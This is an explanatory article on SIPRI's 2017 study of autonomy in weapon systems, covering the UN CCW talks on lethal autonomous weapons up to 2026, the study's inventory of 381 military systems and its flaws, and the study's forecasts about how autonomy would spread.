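# SIPRI's 2017 study of autonomy in weapon systems and how its expectations have held up

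## The study and the UN talks it was written for

The term "autonomous weapon" most commonly means a weapon that can find and attack a target without a person approving that attack. Governments have argued since 2013 about whether to restrict such weapons, mainly at the United Nations in Geneva. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, is a reference study for the diplomats in those talks. It came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control from open sources. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain what autonomy is, which weapons already had it, what drove and hindered its spread, and where the relevant research took place. They drew on technical literature, expert interviews, a survey of military research projects and a dataset of 381 military systems.

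Boulanin, a political scientist, led the one-year project. Verbruggen worked on it as a research assistant and left SIPRI for a doctoral post in Brussels the month the study came out. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work, though according to the acknowledgements the views are the authors' alone.

SIPRI published two working papers by Boulanin in December 2016, before the study. He wrote one of them, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems: A Primer on Autonomy*, because several states had asked for a clearer understanding of what autonomy meant. Its sections on defining autonomy, the technology behind it and how engineers create it reappear under almost the same headings in the second chapter of the 2017 study. The other paper, listed with the primer on nonproliferation.eu, covered the "innovation ecosystem" behind autonomy,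 which is also the subject of the study's fifth chapter.

### The convention and the argument in 2017

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States can add protocols to it, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively. States decide by consensus, so a single country can block any agreement.

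In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A review conference in December 2016 made the talks formal by creating an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

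The GGE almost did not meet in its first year. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, writes in *Report on Activities* (2018) that the president of the convention postponed the session planned for April 2017 and then cancelled it, because states had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, settled its debt later that year. The group met from 13 to 17 November, with 86 countries present and the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair.

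When the study went to press, the Campaign and 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using LAWS. Most other states had said they were not ready to discuss one. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda came out in support of a ban during the meetings that November, bringing the number of states to 22. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Russia and Turkey opposed a ban. The United States and the United Kingdom said it was too early for one, and Israel spoke of the weapons' "futuristic nature". France and Germany proposed a compromise: a non-binding political declaration and code of conduct. Switzerland, which had helped fund the study, as had Germany, supported their proposal.

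Much of this dispute arose because the delegates had no agreed definitions. A delegate who took "autonomous weapon" to mean a machine with something like human understanding could dismiss a ban as a response to science fiction, while one who took it to mean a weapon that picks its own targets could point to examples already in service.

### How the study reached the delegates

SIPRI announced the study as the GGE's first meeting opened. The institute held a lunchtime event on LAWS at the UN's Palais des Nations in Geneva on Wednesday 15 November, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *2017 Session* (2017). That Friday, Boulanin sat on the last of the week's four expert panels. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists him alongside speakers from a standards body, two UN agencies, IBM and a German research institute.

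The meeting log, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), shows the lead author speaking for about eight minutes from 11:12 and then twice more in the discussion. He therefore addressed the GGE within days of the launch, but the records don't establish that delegates discussed his findings, because the log lists only names and times and the timetable mentions no publication. Gill had presented his draft of the group's report the day before.

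### Three ways to define autonomy

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, using sensors and software to interact with its surroundings. People disagree about how much of this ability makes a weapon "autonomous". Following the analyst Paul Scharre, Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish three ways of answering that question.

One way to describe autonomy is by the person's role. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot complete its task without them. For example, software marks a tank on a screen, and a soldier decides whether to fire. A person is *on the loop* if the machine can act alone while they watch and can stop it. A ship's gun works this way when it shoots at incoming missiles too fast for the crew to approve each shot. A person is *out of the loop* if they cannot intervene. A loitering munition is a disposable aircraft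 that circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. If it chooses the target itself and has no radio link home, the people who launched it are out of the loop. Some machines switch between these arrangements during a mission.

Another way is to ask how sophisticated the machine's decisions are. Engineers call a very simple device "automatic", such as a landmine that goes off if the weight on it falls within a set range. They tend to call a machine "automated" if it follows a larger set of rules and copes with some variation, and "autonomous" if it can choose between courses of action to reach a goal, but they dispute where the boundaries lie. The British definition of 2017 required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level of intent and direction". A weapon that only follows fixed rules would not meet that standard, even if it killed people without human help.

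The functional approach is to identify which tasks the machine performs alone. For example, a drone has autonomy in movement but not in attack if it takes off, follows its route and lands by itself, and fires only when its pilot gives the order.

Boulanin and Verbruggen chose the functional approach because a single label for a whole weapon hides important differences between its functions. People may control the firing closely and leave the steering to software, and their control may change during a mission. The risks differ too, since autonomous navigation raises few of the legal and ethical problems of autonomous targeting. An analyst can still apply the other two measures to each function in turn. Boulanin and Verbruggen also chose the approach because they thought the term LAWS had kept states arguing about the level at which a system counts as autonomous, and that discussing functions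 might lead to more agreement.

"Autonomy in weapon systems" covers everything from an autopilot to the choice of whom to kill, which is too broad for a ban. A ban could instead be defined by specific functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) already defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions", meaning that they select and attack targets without human intervention.

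### How a weapon recognises a target

Autonomous targeting relies on automatic target recognition (ATR), a technology that dates from the 1970s. Before a mission, people load the system with a library of signatures, the measurable traits of the things it should find. These are usually shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. The software then compares patterns in the weapon's sensor data with the library. If there are several matches, it ranks them by criteria that people also set in advance.

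Some weapons show the match on an operator's screen as advice, while in others it can lead directly to autonomous engagement, an attack without a person's direct approval. Both may use the same recognition software, which is a good reason to consider how well the machine finds targets separately from who decides to fire.

In the systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined, automatic target recognition (ATR) could not learn new signatures after deployment. It separated military objects from everything else only crudely, by ignoring whatever did not match. Robotic sentry guns, the only type of weapon that used ATR against people, could detect a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Existing systems also could not detect civilians near a target, whom an attacker must take into account under the laws of war. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one system that could recognize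 surrender, a retired South Korean sentry gun that could detect raised arms.

### Eight recommendations to the GGE

The study closes with eight recommendations, none of which takes a side on a ban. The most important ones are about what the talks should cover. Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted delegates to discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than LAWS as a category, and to focus on human control instead of "full" autonomy. They argued that no weapon would ever be fully autonomous, because people would always set its goals and write its software. They thought the GGE should ask how autonomy changes where and when people make decisions in war, and how much human control is enough.

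The argument about full autonomy does not settle the case that worried campaigners, in which a weapon whose goals people fixed in advance can still select a victim hours later. The Campaign's aims for November 2017 included regulating autonomy in weapons' "critical functions", so on this point it was closer to SIPRI's approach than the phrase "killer robots" suggests.

The authors also wanted the GGE to look beyond targeting. Swarming, in which uncrewed vehicles coordinate their actions, can make a force more dangerous without any change in how it selects targets. Image processing that helps a drone navigate may later help it recognise a tank. Delegates also needed an explanation of machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples or experience, and in particular of the difference between a system that learns only in training and one that goes on learning in use.

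The study proposed case studies to tie the legal and ethical debate to real weapons. Loitering munitions were a natural choice because armed forces already had them. Delegates could ask for how long, over what kind of area and under whose supervision it would be lawful and morally acceptable to let one circle. Swarms of small drones, then experimental, would make a harder case. The study also advised the GGE to consult the makers of aircraft, cars and civilian robots, who faced similar problems of testing and supervision.

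The study recommends that any future controls apply to the late stages of weapons development and not to basic research, because civilian and military work both build on that research. But most of the parts needed for autonomous weapons are sold openly, and the study calls the risk that terrorists or criminals would build cheap ones "very real". It mentions export controls and built-in safeguards as possible responses.

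### What the talks did with these ideas

Some of this appeared immediately in the GGE's conclusions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the group agreed in November 2017 that its work should not hamper civilian research, and that it needed to assess how people and machines interact. The overlap is weak evidence that the study influenced the group. Boulanin and Verbruggen record that the ICRC, Switzerland and the UN's disarmament research institute had all taken a functional approach before the study appeared.

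In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. These included using human-machine interaction to ensure that weapons comply with international law, considering the risk that terrorists acquire them, and protecting peaceful uses of the technology. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more demanding task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The parties did not decide what kind of instrument it would be.

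The group kept the term LAWS but came to define it by functions. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology so that the whole can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. This is closer to the definition Norway offered in the same forum in 2017, and to the American one of 2012, than to anything particular to SIPRI. It also covers only targeting, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen had asked for a wider view.

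Human control did become a central and contested subject. In September 2025, delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the agreed wording was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modifies "control". At the final session, Turkey stated for the record that this wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript.

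Pressure for a treaty grew in the meantime. During one week in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that supports such a treaty. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the discussion. The agreed elements require control and human judgment as a means of complying with the law, and require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing case for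 new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

On 21 November 2026, the review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States may use the two years to propose binding or optional rules, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, and around 100 wanted binding ones, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were against.

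## The inventory of 381 military systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted delegates to discuss real weapons, so they compiled a dataset to show which weapons had autonomy and what that autonomy did. In April 2017 it held 381 military systems. More than half of them carried no weapon, and only about one in eight could attack without a person's direct approval.

### How SIPRI built the dataset

Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for systems in service or under development in twelve countries. They chose eleven from SIPRI's ranking of the world's largest arms companies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India and Sweden. They added China, which the ranking leaves out for lack of sales data.

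A system qualified if it had an autonomous function in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management (such as refuelling itself or detecting its own faults). Boulanin and Verbruggen kept the criteria deliberately broad. They included unarmed robots because armed forces might later put weapons on them, and remote-controlled weapons because these might later gain autonomous targeting.

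The information came from open sources, including industry guides, newspapers, company websites, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but often struggled because details were scarce and some sources were biased or hard to translate. They therefore used a colour code to grade the reliability of each entry. In the printed appendix, asterisks mark entries with conflicting information or too few sources. Only four of the weapons listed there as able to attack alone have an asterisk, which seems too few given some of the contradictions described below.

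The dataset holds 175 armed systems, 195 unarmed ones and 11 for which this was unclear. It includes 221 aircraft and other aerial systems. Development was complete for 225 systems and still under way for 131, while 11 had been cancelled and the status of the other 14 was unknown. Boulanin and Verbruggen did not try to be comprehensive, so these proportions can't be generalized to the world's arsenals.

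### From 381 systems to 49

Mobility was the most common use of autonomy. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could steer themselves in some way, though most of those with autonomous navigation only followed coordinates that a person had entered. Targeting came next, with 154 systems. Intelligence (56), interoperability (55) and health management (42) were much less common.

The order changes among armed systems, of which 130 had autonomy in targeting and 83 in mobility. This is partly because many of them were guns or missile launchers that protect a fixed place, a ship or a vehicle and do not need to steer themselves.

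The 154 systems with autonomy in targeting did anything from marking a target on a screen to destroying it. In 50 of them, the software found or tracked targets and a person decided whether to fire. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. In 31 more, mostly air defence systems, the software advised an operator, but Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell whether it could also attack alone. The last 24 were not known to be armed and typically passed information about targets to weapons or commanders.

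The number of weapons in the dataset that could attack on their own was therefore between 49 and 80. A footnote explains that open sources did not show whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The footnote is attached to the figure of 49, but its wording only makes sense for the other 31 systems.

Boulanin and Verbruggen do not list the 49 in one place. However, the appendix entries for weapons with autonomous engagement add up to exactly that number:

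| Type of weapon | Listed | Development completed | Under development | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Active protection for vehicles | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Combat drones (Taranis, UK) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 40 | 4 | 5 |

The "completed" category includes weapons that were not in service, because armed forces had retired them or never bought them. The appendix lists at least one user for 34 of the 40. Most of the 49 were defensive, and most of the defensive ones shot at missiles, rockets or aircraft rather than at people on the ground.

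Others have quoted the total more loosely. *Killer robots: who is making the decisions?* (2018), a briefing by Ben Donaldson, Fred Carver and Ellen Allde for the campaigning charity United Nations Association – UK, states that SIPRI found at least 381 "autonomous systems" made for military use and counts 175 of these as weapon systems. It does not claim that there were 381 autonomous weapons, but "autonomous systems" is still too strong a term, because a surveillance drone qualifies for SIPRI's collection if it can land by itself.

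### Air defence systems

Air defence systems use radar to detect incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and a computer to aim at them. The idea dates from the Second World War, when American engineers built the Mark 56. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the operating principle has not changed since.

The Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships at short range, attacks objects based on how they move. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within a range that people can adjust. None of these checks establishes what the object is. Armed forces therefore give air defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use these paths to define zones where it is safe to fire. Longer-range systems often also send a radio query to the approaching aircraft. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as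 friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile.

Crews can run these systems with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that short-range guns normally fire without waiting for approval because they are the last line of defence, but the two researchers found too little information to compare the rules of different armed forces.

The study counts 89 countries with "automatic" air defence systems, but the label on the accompanying map is "'automatic' or 'semi-automatic'", so the 89 may include countries whose systems always require approval. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, had counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire on their own under human supervision. The difference between the two counts probably has more to do with definitions than with two years of arms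 sales.

The appendix table of 19 systems has gaps and at least one error. It omits Aegis, the American naval combat system, although Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Aegis has a fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. It also lists the tracking range of the LD2000, a Chinese close-in gun, as 3,000 kilometres, which must surely be metres. For comparison, the table gives the Phalanx a range of 5.5 kilometres.

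Aegis also provides the study's main example of human control going wrong. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a combat aircraft descending towards them. A rule that a person must approve each attack would not have saved the passengers, because the crew made the mistake.

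### Active protection systems

Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Sensors detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, a computer works out its speed and path, and the system fires a projectile or a blast to destroy or deflect it. All 17 models in the dataset could do this without a person's approval.

Systems that defend vehicles against anti-tank missiles have to fire without the crew's approval because there is no time to get it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an American calculation that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fires it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance falls to 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off but cannot judge individual shots, so their real decision is whether and where to turn it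 on.

These systems mainly endanger people nearby, because many of them use explosive rounds. American officials worried about the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without harming any civilians, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found little evidence about the effects of such systems in combat.

The text and the appendix give different numbers of models in service. According to the text, armed forces were using seven models, three were under development, six had never been acquired and one was retired. The appendix table lists two as under development and gives at least one user for each of twelve. The text also includes the United States among the ten countries with such vehicles, but shortly afterwards states that it had never acquired or fielded a system.

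### Robotic sentry guns

Robotic sentry guns use ordinary and infrared cameras to watch an area for the heat and movement of a human body. The dataset includes only three: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. They matter more to the ethical debate than their number suggests because their targets are people.

The appendix lists all three sentry guns as capable of autonomous engagement. But in the main text, Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech could only alert an operator. The operator then took control, spoke to the detected person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to shoot. If the text is right, the total of 49 systems with this capability should be 47.

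DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun to detect a person up to three kilometres away, issue a spoken warning and fire, all on its own. Prospective buyers feared it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen this mode.

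The buyers in this case wanted less autonomy than the manufacturer was selling, though this is the company's own account, and a customer could presumably change the setting later. The case still shows that a weapon's place in the inventory depends on what it can do, so its place there is little evidence of how its owners use it.

### Loitering munitions

Most loitering munitions in 2017 were remotely controlled. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational models, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target on their own: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K.

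The Harpy is the oldest, dating from 1994 or earlier, and the appendix lists six users. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which it had successfully used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles against air defences. The Harpy flies to an area that people have chosen in advance and switches on a sensor that detects radar signals. When it finds a radar of the right kind, it dives into the radar. It has no mode in which a person approves the attack. It can circle for two hours, and the newer Harpy NG for nine, so the situation on the ground may change a good deal between launch and attack.

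The other three models also have a mode with a human operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that users of these models reserved the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and preferred an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles. Attacks on radars are comparatively easy to automate because a radar gives off a distinctive signal and is rarely a civilian object, whereas a camera might confuse a civilian object with a tank.

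In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air defence systems, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop, but Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this mode as one in which the operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. By their own definitions, that is closer to a human *on* the loop. The report therefore leaves open whether an operator chose each target or could only reject it. Outsiders can rarely check, because a Harop leaves the same wreckage whether it dives by itself or a person directs it.

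The other five loitering munitions in the appendix were American, British and German projects that were cancelled, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about the weapons' autonomy. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### What the inventory left out

The inventory's biggest omission is guided munitions, such as cruise missiles, torpedoes and homing bombs. Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded them mainly because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. They also doubted that most guided munitions counted as autonomous weapons, since a missile that homes in on a target assigned by a person does not choose its own target.

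The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile does not fit that description. A person gives it a search area and a type of target, and must first consider whether civilians or friendly forces might be in that area. The missile then uses radar to look for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. If several are fired together, they can coordinate to avoid hitting the same vehicle. An operator can guide the missile with a laser, but otherwise nobody approves its choice of target. Boulanin and Verbruggen themselves write that it works much like a loitering munition.

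The dataset contains no missiles, which weakens one of the study's headline findings, that loitering weapons were the only "offensive" type known to find and attack targets autonomously. The finding is true of the dataset only because of that omission. Boulanin and Verbruggen call Brimstone, a missile that was completed in 2008 and had two users, the only operational guided munition that selects its own targets. Yet their appendix also lists three users for a Norwegian anti-ship missile that they describe as working in a similar way. A delegate who relied on the summary would have thought that autonomous attack was almost entirely defensive, with a few Israeli exceptions.

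SIPRI also excluded loitering munitions that could not stay in the air for more than 30 minutes. This removed the American Switchblade, which can circle for about ten minutes and which most specialists would call a loitering munition. The rule was not strictly applied, since the appendix includes two cancelled American projects with a loitering time of exactly 30 minutes. The exclusion probably made little difference to the number of weapons that could attack on their own, because most small models were remotely controlled. But it left out many of the small, portable weapons that were already spreading, so the dataset is a poor baseline for measuring the growth of small attack drones since 2017.

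The choice of countries also limits the survey's coverage. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention that Iran, Poland and Turkey were developing loitering munitions, but their survey of twelve countries included none of the three. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a growing presence of producers from Turkey and Eastern Europe, as well as China and Russia. Repeating the SIPRI survey with the same countries would miss part of that growth.

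### Two other surveys

Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, had completed a comparable survey in 2016. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) describes her dataset of 256 weapons already in service, made by the largest manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Roff identified the manufacturers from SIPRI's ranking. She covered fewer countries than Boulanin and Verbruggen but included guided munitions, which is why they refer readers to her data.

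Roff also measured autonomy differently. She coded each weapon on 15 variables, most of them yes-or-no questions such as whether it can navigate, rank targets or learn. She then combined these into three scores, each with a maximum of 1.0. One covers movement, another covers finding and selecting targets, and the third, called "self-determination", covers the decision to attack, sharing information, planning, changing goals and learning.

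This is useful for following trends across many weapons, but it can hide whether a weapon attacks without approval, which matters most to the GGE. A simple weapon that attacks without approval but cannot plan or learn would get only part of the self-determination score. Boulanin and Verbruggen's categories are cruder, but they separate who decides to attack from how sophisticated the machine is.

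*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) fills part of the gap in data on loitering munitions. It describes the technology, development and use of a global sample of 24 models. Like SIPRI, Watts and Bode worked from open sources, including manufacturers' brochures and government press releases.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites the sample of 24 as evidence that the number of models had rapidly expanded to "at least 24" in 16 countries. A sample cannot show such growth, and SIPRI's dataset already contained 26 loitering munitions with some autonomy in targeting in 2017. That count included cancelled projects but excluded short-range munitions.

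The change in targets is more informative. The four Israeli models in the 2017 study apparently attacked autonomously only when hunting radars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, citing Bode and Watts, report that at least 14 models in the later survey had specifications suggesting they could autonomously target individual people. If so, the technology had moved well beyond radars in six years. But this evidence comes from specifications, often supplied by companies that sell the weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

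## What the study expected, and why

The inventory shows what weapons could do in 2017. To judge what might come next, Boulanin and Verbruggen interviewed experts and read technical literature and the official defence strategies that eleven countries (all those in the dataset except Sweden) had published by March 2017. Only the United States had officially made autonomy central to its military plans, so Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge that the chapter on drivers and obstacles relies mainly on accounts by the US Department of Defense and on commentary about them.

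Such evidence shows what planners wanted and what engineers thought was in the way, but it is a much weaker guide to how fast autonomy would progress. Strategy papers are partly advocacy. Robert Work, the official behind the American strategy, had previously run a think tank that promoted military robots, and the chapter repeatedly cites its reports. The method also misses countries that publish little. Autonomy was known to be a major part of Israel's defence strategy, but no official Israeli document spelled this out, which is a serious gap given Israel's lead in loitering munitions.

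### Why armed forces wanted autonomy

The most important reason for autonomy in targeting is the wish to operate without a radio link. A remotely piloted drone has to send pictures to its pilot and receive commands. An enemy can jam that link, and it barely works under water. To continue the mission without it, software must take over the pilot's tasks. American planners wanted this capability for reconnaissance, supply and strikes in heavily defended areas. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, so the newest uncrewed systems were starting to include anti-jamming protection or other ways to find their position.

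Some tasks, such as missile defence, also have to be done too quickly to wait for a person. The other benefits are more about efficiency. Software does not get tired on long missions, and swarms of cheap machines could restore the numbers that armed forces had lost as weapons became more expensive. Autonomy might also reduce the number of people needed. Keeping one surveillance drone in the air continuously took 30 pilots, sensor operators and mission controllers, plus 80 people to handle the data. A US Air Force study estimated that letting one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more.

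Boulanin and Verbruggen saw rivals reacting to the United States, though they saw no declared arms race in autonomy. Russia planned similar research on a smaller scale. Some Chinese experts suspected that the American strategy was a trap to draw China into a harmful competition.

### Perception, data and machine learning

Autonomy is easiest to build when programmers can describe the task and the surroundings mathematically in advance. This is fairly simple for an aircraft in open sky and very hard for a vehicle in a city. A battlefield is harder still, because the enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

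Target recognition worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose sharply when the weather worsened or the scene became cluttered. The software also made mistakes that no person would make. In one experiment, researchers changed a picture of a lion in a way that people could not see, and the software labelled it a library. In another, software identified objects with more than 99 per cent confidence in images that meant nothing to a human viewer. Even when it identified something correctly, it could not interpret the context. For example, it could detect that a person was running, but not why.

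Machine learning offered a way to improve recognition, because engineers no longer had to write rules for what a tank looks like. In supervised learning, people label many examples with the right answers, and the software finds statistical patterns in them. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and receives a reward when the result is closer to the goal. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in the years up to 2017, builds complex concepts out of simple ones, such as a person out of corners and contours.

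Training a recognition system takes a lot of data, though. The system needs examples of its target in all the weather and surroundings it may encounter, and for many targets, especially people, no such collections existed. Armed forces often classified the suitable images they had, so the researchers who needed them could not share them.

The other difficulty is that neural networks are hard to predict. Engineers can observe a network's inputs and outputs, but they struggle to work out what it has learned, so they cannot be sure how it will respond to something unlike its training data. If it keeps learning in use, it may also learn unintended behaviour. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the software after training, but that does not make the network easier to understand.

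Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that, for these reasons, machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experiments. Intelligence agencies were less cautious, and the United States had reportedly used machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. In SIPRI's announcement of the study, Boulanin said machine learning caused both concern and confusion in the debate.

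### The cost of testing every case

Before an armed force certifies a weapon, engineers have to check that they built it to its specification (verification) and that it does what its users need without unwanted behaviour (validation). They can use formal methods, which means translating the system into mathematics and proving that it will behave correctly in every case. The proof is strong, but it takes more and more computing power as the system becomes more complex. Engineers can also test a sample of cases and infer the rest. Tests can be realistic, but they prove much less than a formal proof does.

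Autonomy makes both harder because it greatly increases the number of possible situations. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations, and each further condition doubles the total. A weapon that reacts to terrain, weather, other machines and people faces far more than thirty. Engineers can test only a sample that they hope is representative, and it may miss a dangerous combination. Learning in use adds a further problem because each new lesson partly rewrites the program, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no reliable method for testing such systems.

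The SIPRI study cites a 2010 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concluded that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but that nobody could certify them, because suitable testing methods did not exist.

### The strain of supervising machines

Having a person watch over software that can't cope with surprises is an imperfect remedy, because people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. They come to rely on the machine and stop checking it, especially if they have other tasks. If it gives many false alarms, they ignore it even when it is right. Attention can start to slip after 30 minutes. In an emergency, a supervisor who has not been following events may need more time to understand them than the situation allows.

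The Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The American general in charge of it at the time described its crews' work as almost twenty-four hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Having a person ready to stop the system is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and it gets weaker when that person has more machines to watch. This is one of the better-supported arguments in the chapter because it draws on experiments and accidents as well as plans.

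### Distrust, law and public opinion

Soldiers have reason to be wary of new technology, because it may fail when their lives depend on it. Michel Goya, a historian and former French colonel, told Boulanin that soldiers prefer tools they know and can see, whereas autonomy is hidden in software. Professional pride also matters. In a survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly drones. Armed forces also buy mainly for the wars they expect to fight. In 2017 many governments did not expect a war between modern militaries, so they saw little need for swarms or autonomous strike aircraft.

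The laws of war set three main rules for an attack. It must be aimed at a military target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Software might estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, but there is no objective measure of military advantage to compare that estimate with.

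Two legal experts, Jeffrey Thurnher and Michael Schmitt, suggested a way round this. They proposed that a person could decide before launch how much harm would be acceptable for each type of target. That judgment would have to remain valid until the weapon struck, so the commander might have to limit the time and area in which it could attack. On this reading, the law restricts where and for how long armed forces can use such weapons, but does not forbid them. To enforce the law, states are supposed to review the legality of new weapons, but fewer than 20 of the 174 parties to the relevant treaty were known to have a procedure for doing so.

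Public opinion was a weaker restraint. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 49 countries, 67 per cent wanted to ban all lethal autonomous weapons. But a study found that Americans became more willing to support such weapons if other countries might develop them or if the weapons would reduce the risk to American forces, and both conditions are likely in a war.

### Money

Autonomy might reduce the number of operators, but it requires more engineers, new training and more testing. How much this matters depends on the size of the weapon. In 2017 anyone could buy a small drone with satellite navigation and a high-definition camera for a few thousand dollars or less. Large weapons, however, were getting more expensive, and their production costs per unit typically rose by 5 to 10 per cent a year. The US Navy had just given up a programme for an uncrewed combat aircraft and put the money into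 crewed jets.

Military procurement also suited hardware better than software. Buying an aircraft can take decades, and its original software may be obsolete by then. The companies with the most money for research were civilian, and they had little reason to accept the paperwork, modest contracts and intellectual property demands that came with military work. Some, including Google DeepMind, refused such work on principle.

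### The seven expectations

From these drivers and obstacles, Boulanin and Verbruggen drew conclusions about the future that are scattered through the study. Seven of them are specific enough to compare with later events:

| Expectation | Pages | Conditions and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed weapons are unlikely to include machine learning | 17–18 | "In the near future", unless engineers solve some of the problems it poses for verification |
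| Autonomy will spread slowly, mainly through small changes | 73 | "For the foreseeable future"; only a drastic change in global security and a major war between modern militaries could speed it up significantly |
| People will have to go on judging tactical information, and the law will require human control or oversight in most circumstances | 66, 75 | "For the foreseeable future", given weak machine perception; the legal point assumes the technology of 2017 |
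| Cooperating groups of machines could become operational, but it is premature to give one operator sole charge of a machine, let alone several | 30, 68 | "In the coming years", according to many experts; the warning assumes the technology of 2017 |
| Virtually anyone could obtain and use small armed systems, while large advanced ones will remain with very few states | 79 | None |
| Expensive platforms are more likely to gain autonomy through upgrades than through new designs | 80 | At least two decades, given the budgets of the time |
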